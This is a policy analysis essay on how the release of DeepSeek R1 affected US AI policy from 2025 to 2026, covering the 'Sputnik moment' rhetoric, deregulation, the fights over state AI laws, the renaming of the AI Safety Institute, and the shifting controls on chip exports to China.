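Google reacted more calmly at first. Hassabis told employees at a February meeting in Paris that Google had more efficient and more capable models than DeepSeek and was "very calm and confident", according to a recording described in NBC Philadelphia's *Google AI chief tells employees company has ‘all the ingredients'*. He thought DeepSeek's cost claims were exaggerated, but he also called its team the best he had seen come out of China. Two weeks later, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told employees working on Gemini, the company's main AI model, that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that the "final race to A.G.I." had begun, meaning the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. He wrote that Google would have to "turbocharge" its efforts, as 9to5Google reported, and criticized employees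 who worked less than 60 hours a week, according to Fortune. Brin wrote about competition in general, and Google was already competing with OpenAI long before R1, so the memo is evidence that the race sped up but only weak evidence that DeepSeek was the cause.

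## The "Sputnik moment" in Washington and the push to accelerate

On Sunday, January 26, 2025, the day before Nvidia's crash, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, alarming Americans who had taken their technological lead for granted. By Monday evening, the phrase had been used on the Senate floor and President Trump had called DeepSeek a "wake-up call".

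Washington's reaction matters because it affects all the American labs at once. Officials can require safety tests before a release, or drop such requirements and urge companies to hurry. In 2025 the Trump administration mostly did the latter, often citing competition with China as a reason. But many who cited R1 that week had wanted the same policies before anyone in Washington was talking about DeepSeek.

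### Who used the phrase, and for what

Andreessen admired R1. He had called it "a profound gift to the world" two days before he posted the Sputnik comparison, which Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in startups that can build on free models, and he had opposed strict AI rules for years. His partner Alex Rampell explained why the comparison was hopeful in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). He recalled that Sputnik had frightened the government into an expensive crash program, and that the United States, which had started behind, had put men on the moon by 1969.

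Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, warned in a floor speech on January 27, recorded as *Artificial Intelligence*, that the country would fall behind if Congress did not lead. He hoped that the previous year's bipartisan work on AI would continue in "a more robust way". In May 2024 he and three other senators had proposed at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense, together with some safeguards, so continuing that work would not have meant less safety. Schumer called R1 "today's announcement", although DeepSeek had released it a week earlier.

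Trump was more cheerful about DeepSeek than the headlines suggested. At a dinner for House Republicans in Florida that evening, he famously said R1 should be a wake-up call for American industries to be "laser-focused on competing to win" (*Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*, 2025). But he also called DeepSeek's cheaper method "a positive", because American companies could use it too and spend less. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

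In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required some AI developers to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. A week later, David Sacks, the investor whom Trump had put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO", as Fox Business reported in *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. Sacks claimed that the order had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would restrict its own.

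This argument was weak, because the duty to report test results applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Few if any released models had reached that threshold by January 2025, so the duty can hardly explain how DeepSeek came so close. Beijing had also recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. Sacks himself gave a better explanation the next day in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, saying that American companies had become "a little bit complacent" because they did not realize how close their Chinese rivals were. He put the American lead at three to six months.

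Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, called DeepSeek a wake-up call that "doesn't change the strategy", which for him was to race faster and tighten export controls on chips. His company had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War" on January 20, the day R1 came out and a week before the panic. According to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China*, Scale AI had also received defense contracts worth nearly $250 million, so it stood to gain if the government saw AI as an arms race.

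### What the United States did after the real Sputnik

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except send radio beeps. The rocket that carried it worried Americans more, because a similar rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. President Dwight Eisenhower tried to calm the public. At a press conference five days after the launch, he said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota". Secret flights by U-2 spy planes had given him a better view of Soviet forces than his critics had, but he could not publish the photographs.

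Events made his calm hard to defend. In November the Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board. On December 6 the United States tried to launch a small satellite on a Vanguard rocket, which rose about four feet, fell back and exploded in front of television cameras. An American satellite reached orbit on January 31, 1958, 119 days after Sputnik. By chance, that is close to the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1, although in 1957 the United States was the follower.

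The government then moved quickly. In 1958 it created NASA, the space agency, and ARPA, a military research agency, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science and languages. Funding for the National Science Foundation, which supports university research, tripled in a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*.

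The alarm also led politicians and journalists to believe, wrongly, in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles, fewer than the United States. But the American buildup that the false belief had helped to start continued, and the government deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

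Yet in late 1958, about a year after Sputnik, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. Public fear of radioactive fallout was a major cause, and Sputnik played a smaller, indirect part. After the launch, Eisenhower had brought scientists into the White House as advisers, and in the spring of 1958 they told him that a halt would favor the United States because its warheads were more advanced. A leader with a close rival may therefore accept limits if they preserve its lead and the rival accepts them too. Nobody who invoked Sputnik in January 2025 mentioned this pause in the remarks that made news.

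### Where the comparison fits R1 and where it fails

The comparison describes the surprise well. R1 caught Washington off guard even though DeepSeek had published its research and everyone knew it used American chips, Tim Fist told the House science committee on April 8 (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). Fist, who works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a research organization in Washington, said that the first American reaction had relied only on DeepSeek's own analysis of its models, and that the government needed a team able to test foreign models before they made headlines. The missile gap grew out of a similar problem, when people debated Soviet strength publicly before they had reliable information about it.

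Fist found the analogy "technically misleading" as an account of who was ahead. The Soviet Union had done something no country had done before, while DeepSeek had approached what American labs could already do. He put DeepSeek about eight months behind, because V3 performed about as well as an Anthropic model that had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. Since that estimate is based on V3, it overstates the gap for R1, though R1 was still behind o1. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, the British defense institute RUSI also saw "few meaningful parallels" and little sign that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI.

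R1 was also easy to copy. Any American company could download it and read how DeepSeek had trained it, whereas the Soviet Union had kept its rocket designs secret. Sacks expected American labs to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency techniques, and Trump was upbeat for the same reason. Much of the technology had originally come from the United States. In a column published by The Manila Times as *A Sputnik moment for AI?* (2025) and also by the Taipei Times (2025), the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu credited DeepSeek with combining American methods more effectively than American companies had. He wrote that it remained to be seen whether Chinese labs could invent new ones.

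But R1's openness also threatened the American position in a way that Sputnik could not, because a free model can become the standard that others build on. Fist counted over 12 million downloads of DeepSeek's models, compared with 24 million for Meta's, and warned that organizations rarely change a model once they have approved it.

People disagreed about what it meant that DeepSeek was a private company. Zakaria wrote in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that this made the episode "a much bigger deal" in some ways. He argued that few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek had succeeded cheaply in the most important technology of the future. Acemoglu replied in effect that one company proves little about a whole economy, especially one that had grown out of a hedge fund and, unlike most Chinese AI firms,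 seemed not to depend on the government. Zakaria's argument would hold only if China had a series of strong labs. Several existed by January 2025, but none had yet overtaken the American leaders.

The American response differed most from that of 1958 in who paid for it. Private investors funded Stargate. Ferguson (2025), writing for Project Syndicate, wanted government and industry to join in an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James told clients to expect more federal money for AI research. In May 2025 the White House instead proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though it wanted to protect AI research. For this administration, speeding up meant removing obstacles for companies, including safety rules.

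### The dispute over whether there is a race to win

Acemoglu also rejected the goal that Andreessen, Sacks and Wang shared. He called the American "zero-sum approach", in which any Chinese gain is an American loss, "unworkable and ill-advised". He argued that it makes sense only if artificial general intelligence is near and the country that builds it first gains a huge geopolitical advantage. If either assumption is wrong, a Chinese model that makes workers more productive or saves energy can benefit both countries, and the United States loses by refusing to cooperate.

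Much of the disagreement about R1 stems from that second assumption. People who expect a decisive prize for the winner will see a lead of a few months as an emergency, while those who expect AI to spread like electricity will ask how well a country uses it. Kat Duffy, a fellow at CFR, took the latter view, arguing that the American focus on ever larger models did not suit most countries, which want useful AI quickly and cheaply. Acemoglu and Duffy made a good case that Washington had not justified its assumption, but they could not show it was false. An AI that speeds up AI research could give its owner a lasting lead, as Zuckerberg suggested that same week.

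Fist wanted the United States to stay ahead, but drew a different lesson from the race than Sacks did. He argued that customers and the military would prefer American models if they were more reliable, and he asked Congress for a large research program on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which he compared in scale to the Human Genome Project. So a close follower can also be a reason to spend more on safety.

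He was more skeptical of safety tests before release. If developers around the world soon publish equally capable open models, he said, one company's tests cannot stop a dangerous ability from spreading. He proposed that labs instead warn the government about new abilities and help it repair weak points, for example in software that hospitals or power plants use. This is a sensible addition, but a lab needs to test its model early to know what to warn about, so using his argument to justify less testing would mean losing the warnings too.

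### From the Paris speech to the Action Plan

The administration gave its clearest statement on AI safety two weeks after the panic, when Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris on February 11. These summits had begun in 2023 as meetings about safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the audience (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

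DeepSeek played little part in Vance's reasoning. He argued that large companies ask for safety regulation to keep out smaller competitors, that European rules burden American firms, and that governments had used AI to push political views. He came closest to discussing DeepSeek when he warned against "cheap tech" that authoritarian regimes subsidize and export, but his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He traced the administration's plans to the executive order Trump had signed in January.

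Trump had asked for an AI Action Plan in that order, and in February the White House invited public comment. The White House (2025) reported more than 10,000 responses. OpenAI's response of March 13, signed by Lehane (2025), emphasized DeepSeek far more than Vance had. Lehane wrote that R1's abilities were "at best on par with several US models", but that it showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled", which went well beyond what outsiders knew about the company.

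Lehane cited this narrowing lead when he asked for relief from state laws. State legislatures had introduced 781 AI bills that year. He argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they volunteered to work with the federal government on risks and testing. His example of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. A "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute, the federal office that tested models for dangers, could run the program. Voluntary cooperation would have replaced legal duties, and companies could have left the program at any time.

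Anthropic, like OpenAI, told the White House that the American lead was small and shrinking, but it focused on the fact that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. It recommended that the government keep the Safety Institute and build up its own capacity to test models. Both companies supported controls on chip exports. They agreed about the gap but disagreed about safety rules, which suggests that the gap alone did not determine what either one asked for.

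A House hearing on April 8, "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive," gave opponents of regulation another platform. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, titled the first section of his testimony "China Has Caught Up" (Thierer, 2025, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). According to Bloomberg Law's *China’s AI Rise Flagged as Risk as US Lacks a Federal Framework* (2025), he told the committee that containing China would not work and that the United States should preserve the freedom to innovate.

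In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as an end to using security to justify regulation. The new name lowered the political standing of safety, but the office continued to test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and how widely people were using them, probably partly in response to DeepSeek. Fist had asked for such assessments in April.

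The White House published the Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on July 23. Its introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and includes the line "Just like we won the space race", which made the Sputnik comparison part of official policy. The section on regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and doesn't mention DeepSeek or China.

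DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in two other parts of the plan. One supports open-weight models because they could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value". The other instructs CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a CSET analysis, described this testing as clearly aimed at the growing popularity of those models.

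The plan did support some safety work. It included a military research program on interpretability and on keeping AI systems under control, and it asked federal agencies to improve the tests they use to evaluate models. The administration was willing to fund safety research and run its own tests, but it was much less willing to impose the duties that would restrain a lab wanting to cut corners.

### The attempts to override state laws

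With Biden's order gone, any binding rules for American labs were most likely to come from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in the race with China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, after members of both parties objected that it would also block laws protecting children and artists.

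That vote is good evidence that fear of a close follower has limits as a political argument. Senators had been hearing about DeepSeek for five months, and all but one of them still voted to leave the states free to regulate.

The administration then tried to do the same without Congress. In the Action Plan, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when distributing certain federal funds, but added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A month later, Sacks told the businessman Marc Benioff that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" he worried "we could lose the AI race", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

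### What was already under way

The dates show how much of this policy existed before the panic of January 27:

| Step | Date in 2025 | What existed before the panic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | January 20 | A promise in the Republican platform of July 2024 |
| Stargate | January 21 | The announcement itself |
| Trump's replacement order | January 23 | The order itself |
| Vance's Paris speech | February 11 | The replacement order, which Vance cited |
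| OpenAI's request for relief from state laws | March 13 | OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in August 2024 |
| Ban on enforcing state laws, in the House bill | May 22 | Thierer's proposal of May 2024 for a pause on such laws |
| New name and tasks for the AI Safety Institute | June | No announced plan |
| AI Action Plan | July 23 | The deadline in the replacement order |

R1 cannot have caused Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order, which came on the day of the model's release and kept a campaign pledge, as Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* noted. Trump signed the replacement order three days later, when few people in Washington had heard of R1. In it, he complained that Biden's rules threatened "American technological leadership", as quoted in RFID Journal's *DeepSeek Emergence Comes as Trump Focuses on AI*. Sacks later dated Trump's instruction to win the AI race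 to his first week in office, according to The Daily Wire's *White House AI Czar Warns Against Regulation*.

The companies' positions also mostly predated R1. In August 2024, OpenAI had argued that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, not California, and that this would help the United States lead. Lehane wrote that the proposals in the March submission came from OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, first published on January 13, a week before R1, though the copyright proposal updated it. The positions of Sacks and OpenAI are therefore not evidence that R1 changed anyone's mind about safety rules.

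R1 also did not visibly speed up the government's work. Trump's January order gave his advisers 180 days to write the Action Plan, as AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* explains, and they published it after 181 days.

R1 mainly changed the justification for the policy. Officials who wanted fewer rules had only been able to warn that China might catch up one day, but now they could point to a Chinese model that millions of Americans had on their phones. R1 also added to the policy itself, most likely the tests of Chinese models and some of the enthusiasm for open ones. It may have kept the administration from compromising, but no public record shows that this happened. The timing test is better at ruling out R1 as the origin of a policy than at measuring how much R1 strengthened it.

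A close follower could give the leader less reason to race. Robert Trager, who codirects an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Meyer that if a fast follower could capture much of the gains, the far higher cost of staying at the frontier "just isn't worth it", though he added that nobody yet knew whether this was so. The White House did not publicly consider that possibility and kept to its goal of dominance.

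The administration's case against regulation also depended little on the size of the American lead. Sacks put the lead at three to six months in January 2025 and again that June, when he warned that strict rules could hand it to China, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. In June 2026, after he had left office, he put it at six to nine months. A longer lead should have left more time for testing. But he told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that "every month counts" and that the US could lose the race if an agency had to approve AI models the way the FDA approves drugs.

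## The push for tighter controls on chips and Chinese models

A leader with a close rival can speed up, or it can try to slow the rival down. The United States had been trying to slow China since October 2022, when it first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the country. After R1, critics said these export controls had failed because a Chinese lab had nearly matched o1 anyway, while supporters wanted to tighten them. The dispute matters for safety because a leader that slows its rival might keep enough of a lead to test its models properly.

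### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, made the best-known argument for tighter controls. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, during the week of the crash, that R1 had made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. He also judged V3 to be somewhat weaker than the best American models of the year before, which he counted as another factor of two, so V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its main model at the time. If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 should have cost about $5 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million.

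The result depends on the factor of four, which is Amodei's guess. If costs only halve each year, the same calculation gives $10 million, which would mean DeepSeek clearly beat the trend. But Hassabis's judgment and the general cost formulas also suggest that V3's efficiency was not exceptional.

Amodei found R1 less impressive than V3. He argued that labs had only just started spending on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a small budget still brought large gains, and any company with a strong base model could build something like o1. He expected this to change quickly once the leaders spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this training. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, the early version that learned to reason without human examples. In 2026, Epoch AI still found the best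 open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones, so his forecast now looks too confident.

Amodei argued that cheaper training does not lead labs to buy fewer chips, because they put the savings into stronger models. Alphabet's and Meta's later spending supported this. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips by then, but China would have to import them, because Huawei, its main chip designer, made weaker ones and possibly too few of them.

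So the controls would determine how many powers had such AI. If China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have it, and China might pull ahead by directing more people and money to military uses. If China did not obtain them, only the United States and its allies would have it for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might make that lead last.

Amodei was right that matching o1 with a modest number of chips does not show that a lab could match a system that needs millions. His claim that only export controls could keep China from getting those chips is harder to defend, because it assumes Chinese chipmakers would stay far behind. He also took no position on distillation, although a follower that learns from the leader's outputs may need fewer chips to come close to matching it. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it benefits from the policy he recommended.

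### Would a longer lead go to safety?

In April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that a longer lead would make AI safer, a claim he had not made in his essay on DeepSeek. He thought well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability reliable before building very powerful AI. Theorists have also studied this idea in formal models.

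A lead over China does not give any single American lab a lead over the others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete closely, and a lab that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to the other two, however far behind China is. The labs could use a national lead for safety only if they all waited, either by agreement or because the government required it. In 2025 the Trump administration was fighting such requirements.

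### What DeepSeek's chips show

Both sides cited the chips that DeepSeek owned. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it had about 60,000 from Nvidia:

| Chip | Estimated number | When DeepSeek could legally buy it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

If the estimate is right, DeepSeek could have bought five of every six chips legally. This supports Amodei's argument that DeepSeek had benefited from gaps that the government was gradually closing. After the government banned the H800, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new rules. The H20 is worse for training models but good for running them, and Amodei wanted to ban it too.

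The H100s are the main evidence for smuggling, since the United States had never allowed their sale to China. After R1 came out, Singapore charged three people in a case about illegal exports of Nvidia chips, which members of Congress linked to DeepSeek. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 H800s for V3's final training run. If its account is accurate, smuggled chips cannot explain that run, though they could have helped with earlier experiments.

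One reply to Amodei is that the controls led Chinese labs to become more efficient. According to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a center for responsible AI at New York University, told a House science subcommittee that a "Cold War" over AI benefits nobody, because "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better". DeepSeek's work with the H800 partly supports her view. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 does, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to make those exchanges efficient.

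Amodei answered that DeepSeek was not far behind its American rivals in chips. He guessed that they had two to three times as many. American labs had also been cutting costs every year without such controls. Even if scarcity did teach DeepSeek to economize, lifting the controls would let it keep its better methods and get more chips.

Another reply is that the controls cost American companies sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the United States, most recently in an April 2026 podcast quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion (Claims Journal, 2025), about an eighth of its revenue for that quarter. But Nvidia kept growing quickly without China, so the argument is more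 convincing as a worry about which country's chips the world will use in ten years than as a complaint about lost sales now.

The third reply is that the controls deepen the rivalry. Amodei hoped that the United States and its allies would gain a "commanding and long-lasting lead", and a Chinese official who read this would have good reason to speed up China's program. China has also threatened to retaliate by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals that American industry needs. But China had set out to build its own chip industry years before 2022, so the controls strengthened a motive it already had.

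### Bills and bans aimed at Chinese models

Some politicians wanted to restrict much more than chips. On January 29, 2025, two days after the crash, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), his office cited DeepSeek as the occasion for the bill.

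Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could damage the American technical lead it was supposed to protect. A ban on importing Chinese AI could, for example, have stopped American companies from downloading R1 and learning from it. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the bill's page at wtfvote.us lists no later action (*Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, 2025).

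Bans on government devices were more successful. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices on January 31, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. That month a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices. These officials worried mainly about privacy, because DeepSeek stores users' conversations in China. The bans were an easy precaution and did little to slow DeepSeek. The privacy risk comes from the app, since someone who runs R1's weights on their own computer does not have to send DeepSeek any data.

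The most detailed accusations came from the House Select Committee on China, which investigates threats from the Chinese government. On April 16, 2025, its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, published a report that called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security. In the committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), they wrote that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85% of its responses to suppress material on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. The figure applies only to questions on politically sensitive subjects.

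The report also shows how alarmed the committee was about the gap. It opens with an unnamed American AI executive who said the country's lead was closer to three months than to the 18 months others in the industry claimed.

The committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around safeguards to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models, and used those models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI could check its own records, but it was accusing a competitor and did not publish them. DeepSeek's later denial to the referees at *Nature* covered only copied reasoning examples, which leaves open whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models as graders.

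"Unlawful" was also a strong word. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs, but breaking a company's terms is not in itself a crime. In 2026, Americans made new accusations of distillation, this time against Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3.

If the charges are true, chip controls alone cannot preserve a lead, because a follower can learn from the leader's models over the internet. So the committee recommended security standards to help American labs prevent distillation. It also wanted to restrict the H20 and to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries.

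### How chip policy changed

The government had restricted the H20 the day before the committee published its report. Over the next 19 months, it changed direction more than once:

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The H20 requires a license | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The government stops enforcing a Biden rule on chip sales worldwide | Looser |
| July 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H20 to China again | Looser |
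| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200, a much stronger chip | Looser |
| January 2026 | A formal rule sets the conditions for H200 sales | Looser |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts chips in data centers abroad | Tighter |

R1 is more likely to have brought about the H20 decision of April 15 (described in Huot-Marchand's *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, 2025) than any other control. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly kept Biden's chip controls as they were, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). Amodei had called for a ban on the H20 days after R1's release, and reasoning models had made a chip that is good at running models more valuable. But the reason the government gave, according to Nvidia, was the risk that H20s would end up in Chinese supercomputers. R1 probably still strengthened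 the case for the decision.

The restriction lasted three months. In July the administration told Nvidia it could resume H20 sales, as Becher explained in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

In December, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump went further and allowed the H200, a successor to the H100 with more than six times the H20's processing power. American policy was now looser than on the day DeepSeek released R1, when the government still banned the weaker H100.

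The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the details in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously been expected to refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but now they judged each one individually. Applications for stronger chips still faced refusal. An American laboratory had to test samples of each shipment, and the seller had to show that the exports would not delay orders from American customers. The seller could ship no more than half as many units of a chip to China as to customers in the United States. The government also collected a 25% tariff by requiring the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China.

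The Bureau said the rule was needed to secure American leadership in AI, the same goal that Amodei and the committee gave for tighter controls.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials granted licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is almost 15 times DeepSeek's estimated stock in early 2025 and not far from the "millions" that Amodei wanted to keep out of China. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

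Few of these chips arrived, mainly because Beijing held them back. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Some went through in the following months, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large imports, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

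### The rules in late 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. Biden's January 2025 rule would have used licenses to limit chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it until November 2026. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centers abroad that Chinese AI companies used, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

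In May 2026 the Bureau reminded exporters that an older rule still required a license to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to another country (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned.

The rule of November 16, 2026, is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on to China. American companies that run data centers in those countries are exempt. Foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licenses. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it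 harder for such companies to train advanced models on American chips. The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

On November 17, the day after the government announced the rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether sales would resume.

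### Why policy loosened when the calls were for tightening

After R1 came out, Amodei, Hawley and the House committee all asked for tighter controls. The administration then let China buy a stronger chip than any China could legally buy at the time of R1's release, and their warnings about a close follower cannot explain that decision.

Trade talks best explain the timing of these decisions. The government restricted the H20 at the height of a tariff war with China. When it reversed the decision in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. The H200 decision followed a summit, and the November 2026 rule came three days before another summit. AsiaOne noted that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings, as a negotiator would to gain something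 to trade. Beijing responded mildly to the latest rule. It extended its pause on the mineral restrictions and kept the option of retaliating later, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Nvidia's lobbying explains why the United States offered the H200 in particular. Trade talks do not explain that choice, since China turned out not to want many H200s. Huang had pressed the administration for months before it eased the H200 rules. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that he and Nvidia were "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips to China.

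Events in November 2026 seem to support her. Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly passing Nvidia chips on to China. Megaspeed says it follows the law. Within days of the resignation, the government tightened its rules. But the scandal also drew attention to smuggling, which is a reason for stricter rules even if Nvidia's influence hadn't changed. Lobbying also doesn't explain why the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, at great cost to Nvidia.

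Lutnick also gave a strategic reason, telling CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and Nvidia's sales in China take business from Huawei. This reasoning conflicts with Amodei's argument mostly over how soon decisive AI systems will arrive. If they are only a year or two away, the computing power that China gains now outweighs any dependence it might develop later, but if they are decades away, Lutnick's approach makes more sense.

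Beijing's behavior counts heavily against the theory that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. It limited H200 imports because it wanted to reduce that dependence, and by August 2026 Chinese chips dominated the domestic market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Sales can't make a buyer dependent if it recognizes that aim and refuses the chips. American officials may have believed the theory anyway, and it gave them a respectable reason for a decision that Nvidia wanted and the trade talks made convenient.

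The administration was also divided. The Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council wrote the November rule, although export controls are the Commerce Department's job. According to AsiaOne, Trump told reporters that one camp hoped for friendly relations with Beijing while the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

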